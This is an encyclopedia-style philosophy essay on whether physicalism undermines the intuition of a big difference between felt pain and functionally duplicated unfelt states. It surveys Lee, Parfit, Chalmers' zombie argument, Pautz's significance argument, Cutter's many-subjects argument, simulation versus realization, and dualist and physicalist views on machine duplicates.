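# Conscious and functionally simulated states: does physicalism undermine the intuition of a big difference?

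## The intuition and the terms needed to discuss it

A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Feeling pain and tasting chocolate are phenomenally conscious states; digesting lunch, as far as anyone knows, is not. Philosophers also call such states "experiences" or "felt states". Many people are convinced that a state someone really feels differs enormously from an inner state that only functions in the same way. This conviction, the big difference intuition, shapes how they think about animals, imagined aliens and machines. It is in tension with physicalism, probably the dominant view of the mind today, which holds that consciousness is wholly physical.

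In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee (2012) illustrates the intuition by comparing ordinary pain with its counterpart in a zombie, an imagined being that matches a conscious person but has no experience. The zombie's state comes from injury, makes the zombie cry out and pull its hand away, and teaches it to avoid the stove, but the zombie feels nothing. Lee observes that we do not think this state is bad in the way that pain is, and that we would say this is because it is nothing like pain. We suppose that the two states differ hugely in their nature and that this difference explains why only one of them is bad. Lee allows that someone could reject that order of explanation, but he thinks this would depart from normal thinking. His evidence is reflection on the case, so it supports his claim only for readers who react as he expects.

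In *The unimportance of identity* (1995), Derek Parfit describes a case that brings out the same conviction without zombies. He holds a deflationary view of personal identity, on which a person's continued existence just consists in certain physical and psychological continuities. On this view, someone who knows how much of his body surgeons will replace, and how the resulting person's mind will connect with his own, already knows everything that will happen. Whether the resulting person will be him is then a question about words, much like whether an audio system is still the same one when half its components are new.

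Parfit refuses to say this about consciousness. He imagines that we are studying an insect or an extraterrestrial and know all the facts about its behaviour and neurophysiology. It wriggles vigorously, apparently because it is injured. Is it in great pain, or is it like a machine that feels nothing? A behaviourist might reply that these are two descriptions of a single state of affairs. "That I find incredible," Parfit writes. He believes that they are two quite different possibilities and that the question could not be merely verbal. He gives no argument here, and the passage mainly shows how strong his conviction is, given how ready he was to call other questions empty. Lee suspects that many physicalists would agree with Parfit, and thinks they would be mistaken.

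### Three claims inside the intuition

The reaction to these cases combines a claim about what is possible, a claim about nature and a claim about morals.

The separability claim is that something could have the function without the feeling. A state's functional role is what it does: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Outward behaviour is only part of this. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves to show no sign of it. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a survey of theories of consciousness written with AI in mind, point out that the Spartans' inner states still register damage and may still produce a desire for the pain to stop. A functional duplicate of a person is a being whose inner states play the same roles as the person's at some stated level of detail, whatever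 it is made of. Lee distinguishes beings that match us only in the causal roles that common sense assigns to beliefs and desires from beings that match the mental architecture psychologists discover by experiment. Most people would probably find it easier to believe that the first kind feels nothing.

An unconscious duplicate is a functional duplicate that has no experience and may have quite different materials inside. A strict zombie is a more extreme case, since it has no experience but matches a conscious person in every physical detail. Physicalists have to say that strict zombies are impossible, but many of them think that unconscious duplicates could exist. Authors do not always observe this distinction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, defines "zombie" in its glossary to include both behavioural and physical duplicates.

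The depth claim is that having or lacking experience is among the deepest differences in nature. Philosophers often put this in terms of natural properties, which mark a real similarity between things rather than an arbitrary grouping. *no ghost in the machine* is an Effective Altruism Forum essay whose author used to accept the depth claim but now rejects it. It compares consciousness, as many people conceive it, to gold. Pyrite looks like gold, but only gold's atoms have 79 protons. Jade is a less natural category, because the word covers more than one kind of stone, and naturalness may come in degrees. In a 1994 passage that Lee takes as a starting point, Galen Strawson made the depth claim in its boldest form, calling the line between experiencing beings and others "arguably the most important theoretical line to be drawn in the whole of reality".

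The moral claim is that experience decides what we owe a being. As Lee describes common opinion, a creature without consciousness lacks something that it would need in order to deserve respect for its own sake, and a person who permanently loses consciousness loses what is valuable in living. (Lee also describes an epistemic importance that people attach to consciousness, as a special way of being in touch with the world and with one's own mind.)

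A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, a physicalist might think that human pain is a particular kind of neural activity, and that an alien with a different internal makeup could have a state that plays the functional role of pain but isn't felt. This physicalist accepts separability, but may also think the difference matters little, either to an account of what exists or to how we should treat the alien. Lee's deflationary pluralism, on which consciousness is one of several properties of about equal significance, allows this combination.

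Someone can also accept depth without the other claims. Some philosophers think that "pain" means a state with a certain role, and they deny that anything could have the role and lack the feeling. Lee notes that they could still agree with Strawson about the importance of the line. They could also reject the moral claim because, as Chandaria and colleagues point out, consciousness and moral status do not entail each other. A being might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant and so have no welfare to protect. Conversely, some philosophers ground moral status in something other than consciousness, such as a stake in one's own continued existence.

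Illusionists deny that phenomenal properties exist, so they cannot regard them as a deep feature of the world or as something that a duplicate might lack. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Keith Frankish (2024) argues that consciousness, as illusionists understand it, can still ground ethical value. He keeps the moral claim in a revised form, since what grounds value is no longer phenomenal consciousness as philosophers usually define it.

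Even so, if Lee is right about the order of explanation, most people believe the moral claim largely because they believe the depth claim. A good argument against the depth claim would then remove the usual reason for believing the moral claim, without showing that the moral claim is false.

### Physicalism, dualism and their varieties

Physicalism, called materialism in older texts, is the view that everything about the mind either is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Philosophers express this dependence by saying that the mental supervenes on the physical, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. A dualist can accept this as a law of nature that might have been otherwise. Chandaria and colleagues explain that physicalists therefore need the dependence to hold in every possible world, and cite a formulation by Frank Jackson, on which any minimal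 physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect. If that is true, strict zombies are impossible, which is why some dualists argue that physicalism is false because zombies are conceivable.

Dualists hold that the mental is something over and above the physical. René Descartes thought mind and body are different substances, and neither he nor his successors satisfactorily explained how the two could act on each other. Property dualists believe in only one kind of substance, but they think some physical things, including brains, also have mental properties that are not reducible to physical ones. They think basic laws of nature connect the two kinds of property.

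Physicalists disagree about what sort of physical thing an experience is. Identity theorists say it is a particular physical or biological state. The experience of red, for example, just is a certain state of the brain. Functionalists say that being in a mental state is being in a state with a certain functional role. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate functionalism with the heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalists add that the roles are information-processing roles, but a functionalist need not accept that. Someone might think, for example, that the role of pain includes specific effects on hormones. Identity theory and functionalism have different implications for duplicates.

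| View | What pain is | Could a functional duplicate lack it? | Could a physical duplicate lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property dualism | A further property, which laws of nature tie to physical states | In principle yes; in our world it depends on the laws | Yes, in a world with different laws |
| Identity theory | A particular physical or biological state | Yes, if the duplicate lacks that state | No |
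| Functionalism | A state with a certain functional role | No, if the duplicate matches us at the level of detail that matters | No |

Physicalists also disagree about how much a person could work out from the physical facts. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, calls the two main positions type-A and type-B. Type-A physicalists hold that someone who knew all the physical truths could in principle derive the truths about experience. His *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* describes type-A physicalism as the view that once we have explained how a mind performs its functions, we have explained everything. Type-B physicalists accept that there is a further problem about experience and that the truths about it can't be derived from the physical truths, but they still hold that experience is physical. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Chalmers on consciousness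 and its place in nature, contd* (2011), call these positions a priori and a posteriori physicalism, respectively. We can know an a priori truth by reasoning alone, while knowing an a posteriori truth requires observation.

David Papineau argues that pain could be a physical state even if nobody could derive one from the other, because we have two ways of thinking about a single property, just as we have two names, "Judy Garland" and "Frances Gumm", for a single woman. A person might know both names for years without realising that they refer to the same woman, and thinking harder about the names would not help. Water and H2O are a more popular comparison, but an essay on the website Reducing Suffering objects to it. The essay argues that our concept of water is the concept of a substance that behaves in certain ways, so an account of how H2O molecules behave leaves nothing about water unexplained.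 If the objection is sound, water is a better model for type-A physicalism than for type-B.

This second division does not match the first. A functionalist is type-A if she thinks that the role of pain is part of the meaning of the word, but may be type-B if she thinks that science has to discover which role constitutes pain. The division matters for the big difference intuition because a type-B physicalist can easily conceive of pain in Lee's zombie and still deny that zombie pain is possible, so being able to imagine it does not commit anyone to dualism.

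### Life as an example of a high-level property

Few physicalists think consciousness is a basic ingredient of the world like mass or charge. They usually take it to be a high-level property, which a thing has because of how its more basic parts are arranged. Being alive is a familiar example. An oak is alive because of what its molecules do together as it takes in energy, repairs itself and grows, although no single molecule is alive. People once thought living things must also contain a vital force, and Chandaria and colleagues describe how that idea disappeared when biologists came to understand metabolism, cells and genetics. The difference between a live oak and a dead one is still real and often important, but it involves no extra ingredient beyond the chemistry.

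Parfit uses life to explain what it means for one fact to "just consist in" others. Suppose brain damage makes a man irreversibly unconscious while his heart and other organs keep functioning. Parfit says that the man is still alive, and that his being alive is not an independent fact, because it just consists in the functioning of those organs.

Lee states the corresponding hypothesis about consciousness more exactly. On the physicalist view he discusses, phenomenal consciousness has a complex real definition in non-psychological terms. A real definition states what a thing is, rather than what its name means, so reflection alone may never reveal it. Lee thinks the most plausible definition would describe a structure or a pattern of functions, ultimately in terms of physical quantities such as mass, charge and spin.

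The comparison with life is imperfect. If we know that the patient's heart is beating, and understand the word "alive", we can work out that he is alive. Parfit denies that we could work out all the relevant facts about a person in the same way from the movements of the particles in his body. A type-B physicalist will say something similar about pain and the brain. She can agree that pain is as physical as life, and still expect the step from the lower-level facts to the higher-level fact to feel quite different in the two cases.

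### Three things called simulation

People sometimes call an unfelt state that has the same function as pain "simulated pain". The word "simulated" is confusing because it can refer to outward mimicry, a computer model that describes a process, or a system that reproduces the process's inner causal organisation.

Ryota Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, have a toy example that makes the contrast exact. A system contains two variables, *x* and *y*, each of which is always 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1, and its output is the current value of *x*. It changes by the rule

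*x*(t+1) = *y*(t)  and  *y*(t+1) = *x*(t) ⊕ *u*(t),

where ⊕ yields 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise 0. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs run 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

One way to imitate the system is to record that string of outputs and play it back. The recording is perfect for this run but wrong for others. If the first input had been 0, for example, the real system would have kept producing 0. A better imitation is a table that lists the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs. No one could distinguish an ideal table from the original by inputs and outputs alone. Both devices are still outward mimicry, because neither needs to contain anything that works as *y* does. Suppose an experimenter changes *y* from 0 to 1 in the original system at the moment the output first becomes 1. The next output will then be 1 instead of 0.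 The table has no component that the experimenter could change to produce this effect, unless its builder has given it the original's inner workings.

A silicon machine with two registers that update by the same rule does have such a component, and it responds to the experimenter's interference exactly as the original would. It reproduces the original's inner causal organisation, and Kanai and Ma call this relation realization. They don't claim that the toy system is conscious, but they require the states of a realizing system to be genuine, causally effective divisions within it. Without that condition, an observer with an ingenious enough code could find almost any computation in almost any object.

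A descriptive model is different again. The numbers in a climate model represent pressure, temperature and wind because people interpret them that way, and simulating rain does not make the computer wet. Critics of machine consciousness often say that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. Kanai and Ma reply that a brain simulation may be more than a description. The computer running it is itself a physical system and might also reproduce the brain's causal organisation. If it does, calling it a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. They add that such a machine would still not be a duplicate in their sense, which also requires the same physical constitution. They are explicit that they are assuming consciousness depends on inner causal organisation. An identity theorist who ties pain to a biological state can reject that assumption.

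The intuition faces little difficulty with mimicry. A recording of a scream has nothing inside it that functions like pain, so it is no puzzle that the recording feels nothing. Chandaria and colleagues make the related point that AI systems trained to reproduce human conversation will produce the usual signs of feeling whether or not the underlying states are present. The harder comparison is between a felt pain and a state with the same causal organisation, down to whatever level of detail one specifies.

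### The question for physicalists

If consciousness is a high-level property, whether separability survives depends on the kind of physicalism. An identity theorist can keep it, but a functionalist has to give it up for any duplicate that matches us at the right level. Depth faces a more general difficulty. Lee accepts that consciousness would be obviously significant if it were fundamental to reality, but there are many high-level properties, and it is not clear why one complex arrangement of matter should be deeply different from another that does the same job. The moral claim may then need some other support. Parfit's injured creature shows how uncomfortable this is for a physicalist. If its pain just consists in facts about its nervous system, an observer who knows all of those facts apparently has nothing left to learn about its pain, yet most people would still want to know whether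 the creature is in pain.

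## The view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world

Galen Strawson's claim about the line between experiencing beings and everything else would be easiest to defend if experience were fundamental. A property is fundamental if having it does not consist in anything further, which is true of electric charge as far as physicists know. If pain were also fundamental, a person in pain would differ from an unconscious duplicate in a basic property, not only in how their parts are arranged. Strawson thought this was compatible with physicalism. He called himself a materialist in 1994, and later argued that a physicalist who takes experience seriously should count it among the basic properties of matter.

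Most philosophers do not think consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world. Hedda Hassel Mørch's *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023) introduces the views of a significant minority who reject physicalism, partly because it may seem impossible to capture in physical terms what it is like to see red or to be in pain.

### The zombie argument

The best-known argument for the minority view is the zombie argument, which Chalmers defends in *The Conscious Mind*. It has three premises:

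1. We can conceive of a world that matches ours in every physical detail but contains no experience.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not by themselves fix the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.

Let *P* stand for the complete physical truth about our world and *Q* for some truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain. The argument is that "*P* and not-*Q*" is conceivable, that it is therefore possible, and that physicalism is therefore false. Few physicalists object to the last step, since physicalism rules out the possibility of *P* without *Q*.

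When Chalmers says that we can conceive of the zombie world, he means that no amount of reasoning would uncover a contradiction in its description. A beginner in mathematics may think she can conceive of a largest prime number, but a short proof will show her that the idea is contradictory. Similarly, nobody can coherently describe everything that a living oak's molecules do and then add that the oak is not alive. Chalmers argues that almost everything is like life in this way and that consciousness is the exception. If he is right, experience is nearly alone in not following from the arrangement of matter, which is why the argument bears on the depth claim.

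The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* quotes Chalmers, who treats experience as an exception because even if scientists explained how we tell things apart, access our own inner states and report on them, we could still ask why experience accompanies these functions. Type-A physicalists think nothing would be left to ask, and they deny that anyone can really conceive of zombies.

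Type-B physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. They most often cite a precedent from Saul Kripke's work on names and necessity. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could conceive of water without hydrogen and not contradict themselves. But water is H2O, so water without hydrogen was never possible. Similarly, if pain is a physical state, a physical duplicate of someone in pain must also be in pain, even though we can conceive of one that isn't.

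Chalmers replies that the two cases differ. The person who seemed to imagine water without hydrogen was imagining a possible situation, in which some other clear liquid fills the rivers, but described it wrongly. This explanation works because something can look and taste like water without being water. It is hard to see how it would work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. The type-B physicalist therefore has to say that the zombie world is impossible even though its description is coherent and no one has misdescribed anything. Chalmers thinks we have no other example of this kind of impossibility.

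Type-B physicalists usually respond that identities, such as Judy Garland being Frances Gumm, need no further explanation. They still have to explain why zombies seem possible, and to do this they appeal to our two ways of thinking about pain. When we think about pain by having it or remembering it, we learn nothing about neurons or functional roles, so zombies would seem possible to us even if physicalism were true.

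The disagreement depends largely on how much we learn about pain by feeling it. If feeling pain reveals its essential nature, we should expect to notice if pain were a pattern of neural firing, and the inference from conceivability to possibility looks strong. If feeling pain only lets us identify it, as we can identify salt by taste without knowing its chemistry, then what we can imagine is a poor guide to what pain could exist without.

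### Pautz's significance argument

The possibility of zombies would not show that what they lack is important. Another group of arguments starts from the importance of consciousness and concludes that nothing reducible to the physical could have that importance. Adam Pautz's *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness* (2017) presents a version designed to work even if type-B physicalists are right about zombies.

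Pautz starts from the fact that experience makes us aware of properties. Someone who hallucinates a blue sphere, a purple oval and a green cube can learn from the hallucination that blue is more like purple than like green, although nothing in front of her has those colours. Pautz concludes that having an experience involves standing in a certain relation to colours and shapes, which he calls the conscious-of relation. He thinks this relation is significant in three ways: it is unlike any other relation, it gives us reasons for belief, and it lets us think about definite qualities.

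A reductive physicalist must identify the conscious-of relation with some physical relation, and Pautz thinks the best candidate is a kind of tracking. On this account, to be conscious of a colour is to be in an inner state that the colour normally causes and that is available to thought. A thermometer tracks temperature, but it is not conscious of temperature because its states are not available to thought. Colours must then be physical properties of surfaces, such as dispositions to reflect certain proportions of light.

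Pautz then imagines a planet, Black-and-White Earth, on which every object contains a smaller one. The outer objects are always black, grey or white. Black ones contain red ones, grey ones contain reddish-orange ones, and white ones contain green ones, and a very fast chemical process keeps these pairings constant. When an inhabitant called Mary looks at a black rock, her visual system responds both to the black outside and to the red inside. Presumably she is conscious only of the black. The physicalist may say that this is because consciousness is a particular tracking relation, "tracking-17", which Mary bears to black and not to red. But Mary also bears a relation, "tracking-18", to red and not to black. It is defined in the same way, except that it reaches one link further along the causal chain.

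The argument about dissimilarity runs as follows:

- Tracking-17 and tracking-18 are nearly identical.
- If reductive physicalism is true, being conscious of a colour just is bearing tracking-17 to it.
- So if reductive physicalism is true, Mary's relation to the black she sees is nearly identical to her relation to the red of which she is not conscious at all.
- That conclusion is false, so reductive physicalism is false.

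In *The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance*, a talk based on the paper, Pautz calls the principle behind the last step "Big Difference". According to this principle, if someone is conscious of black and has never been conscious of red, her relation to black is very different from her relation to red. He thinks Mary could know this by introspection, and he compares denying it to claiming that red closely resembles middle C. He also imagines someone who tells a friend that she is in a state nearly identical to this morning's headache, but that the friend needn't worry because the new state is not an experience.

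A physicalist can argue that Mary can't compare the two relations by introspection, because it acquaints her with the black of the rock but not with her relation to the red. "There is nothing it is like" to be related to the red means that the red does not appear in her experience. It is a further claim that the two relations are therefore unalike. Pautz answers that we know some truths about resemblance without investigation, for instance that only a colour can closely resemble a colour. This example supports his answer less than he thinks, because we have experienced both colours and sounds, but nobody has experienced an unconscious relation.

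Pautz's argument about reasons does not depend on such a comparison. Suppose Mary sees something black, something dark grey and something white side by side, and tracking-17 gives her a reason to believe that black is more like dark grey than like white. If tracking-18 gives her a similar reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than like green, then she has reasons for beliefs about colours she has never seen or heard of, and she would gain no new ones when someone broke the rocks open. If it does not, then one relation gives reasons while a very similar relation gives none. Pautz thinks that this would violate what he calls the small difference principle: if a property necessarily has a certain significance for what we should do or believe, an intrinsically very similar property must have a similar significance. It would be like saying that we have a reason to stop a pain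 but no reason at all to stop a slightly weaker one.

Physicalists who reject the small difference principle can point out that both states in Pautz's example are pains. We may expect them to matter alike because both hurt, not because any two intrinsically similar states must matter alike. Physicalists who accept the principle can give the "yes" answer, which Pautz attributes to Lee, and try to make it less strange. On the tracking account, the same thought is about black under one relation and about red under the other. The extra reason would therefore support a second reading of a thought Mary already has, without enabling her to form any new belief about red. Pautz would reply that Mary still has no reason of any kind to believe anything about red, and most readers will probably find this somewhat persuasive.

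Pautz's argument about thought concerns a simpler Mary, perhaps a small child, who smells spilled perfume and thinks about the smell. Both a chemical property of the air and a neural property of her brain help to cause her thought. Some physicalists identify the smell with the chemical property and others with the neural one. Pautz asks what physical fact could make her thought about one rather than the other. He would accept that nothing settles this for an insect or robot without experience, but he thinks it is absurd to say the same of Mary, because a single quality has caught her attention. She is also too unsophisticated to have a theory of smells that might settle it. A physicalist can accept the indeterminacy and say that having a vivid smell in mind does not require a fact about which physical property it is. The physicalist must then also accept Pautz's further consequence, that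 it may be indeterminate whether a disembodied brain exactly like Mary's would smell anything.

The blog post *Mary and the Secret Stones* (2018), on Conscious Entities, criticises Pautz for apparently relying on a distinction between "primary" qualities such as shape and "secondary" ones such as colour. This does little to weaken his argument, because he can rebuild it using shapes alone, by putting an oval object inside every round one. His assumption that experience essentially relates us to properties like roundness, which nothing in the brain needs to have, is more open to challenge. He uses it to exclude theories on which we are aware only of properties of our own brains, such as those of Papineau and the philosopher Ned Block. Papineau and Block have to explain why experience seems to be about a world of coloured shapes, but the tracking relations of Black-and-White Earth pose no problem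 for them.

Pautz argues against the claim that the conscious-of relation is identical with some physical relation, but he does not conclude that dualism is true. He regards the relation as irreducible and unlike anything else in nature, and adds that the physical facts might still ground it, meaning that they make it obtain without being identical to it. A physicalist who accepts this could keep the depth claim but would give up much of physicalism's simplicity, since Pautz concedes that special principles linking brain states to irreducible experiences complicate our picture of the world as much as a dualist's laws do.

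### Cutter on pain and small physical differences

Moral significance is the starting point for Brian Cutter (2017), in *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness*. In a later paper, *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter states moral premises that a physicalist would have to reject. Consider the atoms at the edge of someone's body. Some are about to leave in her breath and others are only just becoming part of her. Many slightly different collections of atoms are therefore equally good candidates for being her body. Cutter argues:

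- Only one conscious being is sitting in her chair.
- If physicalism is true, at least one of the candidates is conscious.
- If physicalism is true and at least one is conscious, then many are.
- So physicalism is false.

Cutter says that many of the candidates would be conscious partly because of a principle he calls descriptive-normative proportionality. It says that a huge difference in how good or bad two situations are cannot consist in a minuscule difference in the underlying facts. Suppose that one candidate is in excruciating pain and that another, a few atoms smaller, feels nothing. The first is far worse off, but if physicalism is true, only those few atoms could make the difference, which Cutter finds incredible. He holds a parallel principle about experience itself, that the difference between agony and feeling nothing cannot consist in something so small.

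Cutter accepts that tiny differences can *cause* enormous ones. One more straw may break a camel's back, but the break does not consist in the extra straw. He thinks dualists can therefore avoid the problem, because they hold that laws of nature connect bodies with experiences. Those laws might give experience to only one of the many candidates, even one selected at random. Such a law looks ad hoc, and Cutter's defence of dualism depends on the laws not being much more complicated than their rivals.

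Theodore Sider offers physicalists a way to avoid positing a crowd of overlapping conscious beings. A house minus one window is not a second house, because nothing counts as a house if it is part of a larger house. Perhaps, similarly, nothing counts as conscious if it is a large part of something that would otherwise be conscious. Cutter, borrowing Kant's phrase, calls this a "wretched subterfuge". Refusing to call the smaller thing conscious does not make it any better off if it has all the intrinsic properties of someone in agony.

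Lee's deflationary pluralist can say that the other candidates are in states that matter just as much as pain, whether or not these states are conscious. Cutter concedes that this respects proportionality, but objects that it makes us weigh suffering wrongly. A large person contains far more candidates than a small one because they have far more surplus atoms. If each candidate counts, we should relieve a large person's headache before a small person's equally bad one. A physicalist could respond by counting a pain once, however many overlapping bodies share it. Cutter answers that it also matters who suffers, and that a physical pain in the brain itself has many slightly smaller near-copies. Neither point seems decisive. We already count overlapping clouds as one cloud, and someone who cares about suffering could adopt a similar rule without treating people as mere containers for experiences.

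A more general worry is that we can't infer metaphysical claims from moral ones. For example, we shouldn't infer that recycling helps the environment from the claim that we ought to recycle. Cutter agrees that such reasoning is often illegitimate, but thinks it is sometimes legitimate. For instance, he thinks we may reject a theory of objects if it implies that nobody who made a promise last month still exists to keep it. Gerald Harrison goes further, arguing from our moral intuitions that the bearers of experience have no size or mass and so are not physical.

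Significance arguments need the conditional claim that consciousness would not be so significant if it were physical, but physicalists can accept this claim too. *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* relies on a similar conditional, but keeps physicalism and gives up the significance. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019) describes the same reversal in a related dispute, where one side argues that consciousness does not matter because it makes no difference, and the other argues that it must make a difference because it matters. A physicalist can also deny the conditional, as Leonard Dung does in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*. The conditional alone therefore does not settle whether to give up physicalism or the importance of consciousness, and people who feel sure that consciousness is important will find Pautz and Cutter much more persuasive than others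 do.

### Which things would have experience

Property dualists count experience among the world's basic properties, alongside physical ones. They therefore cannot tell which things are conscious without knowing the laws that connect experience with the physical.

Those laws might apply only to rare and complicated systems. *Panpsychism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes "strong emergence" as the idea that consciousness comes into being at certain levels of organisation, although nothing about the physical parts guarantees that it will. Pautz defends a version in *New Arguments for an Emergentist Theory of Consciousness* (2017), proposing that brains of a certain complexity do something unlike anything else in nature. This position fits Strawson's line well, because it gives a few beings a basic property that rocks and rivers lack. Pautz also raises a difficulty for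 it. Soon after the Big Bang, every property was presumably physical or built up from physical ones, and it seems odd that nature later started producing an entirely new kind.

Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, avoid adding anything to physics. Physicists describe mass by how things resist acceleration and attract each other, and charge by how they attract and repel. These descriptions cover what matter does, and arguably leave out what it is in itself. Russellian monists suggest that experience, or something that gives rise to it, is the intrinsic nature behind mass and charge. In *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*, Patrick Lewtas (2014) uses a similar contrast to argue against physicalism. He claims that the physical, as physicalists must understand it, consists entirely of extrinsic properties, which a thing has through its relations to other things,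 while consciousness is at least partly intrinsic.

On this view, someone who imagines a zombie imagines a duplicate of everything matter does but leaves out what matter is in itself. A duplicate that matched in both respects would be conscious. Chalmers accepts that the zombie argument leaves this possibility open, and Cutter treats one form of the view as a variety of physicalism.

If the intrinsic nature of matter is experience, Russellian monism is a form of panpsychism, the view that at least some of the basic constituents of the world have very simple experiences. A dualist could also be a panpsychist, if she thought that the laws connecting matter and experience gave experiences to particles. Other Russellian monists think that particles have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but produce experience in the right combination. Both groups of Russellian monists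 need to explain how the properties of particles combine to form experiences like ours. A panpsychist can think that electrons have experiences without thinking that a table does, because there might be nothing it is like to be the whole table.

Panpsychism supports the big difference intuition only awkwardly. If every electron has some experience, no basic things fall on the experienceless side of Strawson's line. The line can still separate people from tables, but only if it separates wholes that have experiences of their own from wholes that merely have experiencing parts. If that depends on how the parts fit together, the difference between a person and a table is again one of arrangement, and the panpsychist, like the physicalist, has to explain why this arrangement should be so special. The problem is worse for someone who believes only in protophenomenal properties, because on that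 view the ingredients of experience are fundamental but experience itself is not.

### Whether being fundamental makes a property important

Two things can differ in a fundamental property without the difference having the kind of importance that people attribute to consciousness. For example, electrons have electric charge and neutrinos don't. This difference is as basic as any in physics, and physicists could explain very little without it. But nobody thinks that neutrinos are worse off for lacking charge, or that we should treat electrons with more consideration.

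A fundamental property need not be dramatically different from other properties. Pautz observes that each exact value of mass is usually taken to be perfectly natural, although it closely resembles the values next to it. He also describes how a relation could be dramatically different without being fundamental. Euclid and Ptolemy believed that we see by sending out rays from our eyes. Suppose they had been right, and that each ray contained an enormous variety of particles in a configuration found nowhere else. Being conscious of something would then be a complicated physical relation with a very long definition, but still strikingly unlike every other relation.

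A dualist can reply that experience is both fundamental and unique, and that her case never rested on fundamentality alone. Asked why experience matters more than charge, she will probably say that pain hurts, unlike charge. That is a good answer, but a physicalist can give it too unless the dualist has already shown that hurting could not be physical. Dualism does add a way to satisfy proportionality principles like Cutter's. If pain is a basic property, then a being that has it differs greatly from one that lacks it, and an equally great moral difference between them needs no special explanation. For people who accept those principles, fundamentality therefore removes an obstacle to believing that pain is important, but the importance itself has to come from what pain is like.

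### Experience without effects

Many philosophers believe that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If so, brain activity fully explains why an injured person screams, and non-physical pain adds nothing to the explanation. The same applies to everything she says about her pain. Her zombie twin, which has the same brain activity but no feelings, also says that it is in agony and may argue that feeling is more fundamental than function.

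In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* (2021), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll uses the zombie argument to defend physicalism against panpsychism. He thinks talking about conscious experiences helps us understand how people live and behave, although the notion of consciousness plays no part at more fundamental levels. If zombies would behave just as we do, he argues, the property they lack doesn't help us understand how people live and behave, so it is a poor candidate for what we mean by "consciousness".

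The difficulty also affects the intuition of a big difference. Part of the evidence for a deep divide between conscious and functionally simulated states is that people become convinced of it when they reflect on their experience. But if experience has no effects, their saying so can be fully explained without reference to experience, and the same explanation would hold if they were wrong.

Some dualists, called interactionists, reply that experience affects the brain, so physical causes alone cannot fully explain what the brain does. Pain could then help cause our talk of pain, but this view predicts that some brain activity lacks a sufficient physical cause, and neuroscientists have not found any such activity. Chalmers has argued instead that a person's belief that she is in pain is justified because the pain is directly present to her and is part of her evidence, not because the pain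 caused the belief. Her zombie twin has no such evidence. This may show that she is entitled to her belief, but it does not explain why what she says is true, except by appealing to laws that happen to match feelings with the brain states that produce the right words.

Russellian monists are better placed, since they hold that experience itself produces the effects physicists describe. But physicists' equations would be the same if matter had some other intrinsic nature, so it is hard to see how the particular character of pain, rather than another nature in the same role, could explain why we describe pain as we do.

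Even if pain had no effects, agony would still be terrible for the person feeling it, so someone who cares about pain for its own sake may be unmoved by the objection. But she should be less confident that what she says about her pain is evidence of what sort of thing pain is.

### What dualists can say about functional duplicates

Chalmers is a dualist, but he thinks that a silicon duplicate of a person would feel what the person feels if it copied their functional organisation in enough detail. He holds that zombies are possible in worlds with other laws, but that the laws of our world tie experience to functional organisation at that level of detail. He supports this conclusion with thought experiments about "fading" and "dancing" experiences.

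Other laws would give a different result. Integrated information theory links consciousness to a quantity called Φ, which measures how far a system's causal structure forms a unified whole. Cutter mentions Mørch's suggestion that a dualist could treat maximal Φ as the physical cause of consciousness rather than as consciousness itself. A conventional computer can carry out a brain's functions with very different physical connections among its parts, so supporters of the theory generally expect such a computer to have little or no consciousness. A dualist who accepted this law, or who believed that the laws apply only to living tissue, would expect some functional duplicates to feel nothing.

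If experience has no effects, we cannot easily tell by observation which of these laws holds, because the duplicates will do and say the same things under any of them. So Chalmers relies on thought experiments and on the assumption that the laws are reasonably simple and do not make experience vanish while everything a person thinks and says stays the same. A dualist may therefore be certain that pain differs enormously from an unfelt state with the same function, but not know whether any machine will ever be in such an unfelt state.

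## Whether a functional duplicate would be conscious: two physicalist answers

Suppose a copy of an injured person has silicon chips in place of neurons, and the chips affect one another exactly as her neurons do. Physicalism implies that the physical facts about this copy settle whether it feels anything, but it leaves open which of those facts matter. Functionalists think the copy's organisation is enough for it to feel pain, while an identity theorist may think pain depends on something about neurons that chips lack.

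### Why organisation might be enough

Functionalists have traditionally argued from the variety of creatures that seem to feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how philosophers used this variety against early identity theories. If many distinct physical kinds can realise the same pain, pain can't be identical with any one of them. Presumably, the creatures share a functional role.

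This argument is weaker than it looks. In a note to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) reports William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's reply that the argument relies on describing mental states coarsely but brains finely. Human and octopus brains have a lot in common if we describe them as loosely as we usually describe pain, while a precise description of pain would probably show that an octopus's pain works differently from ours.

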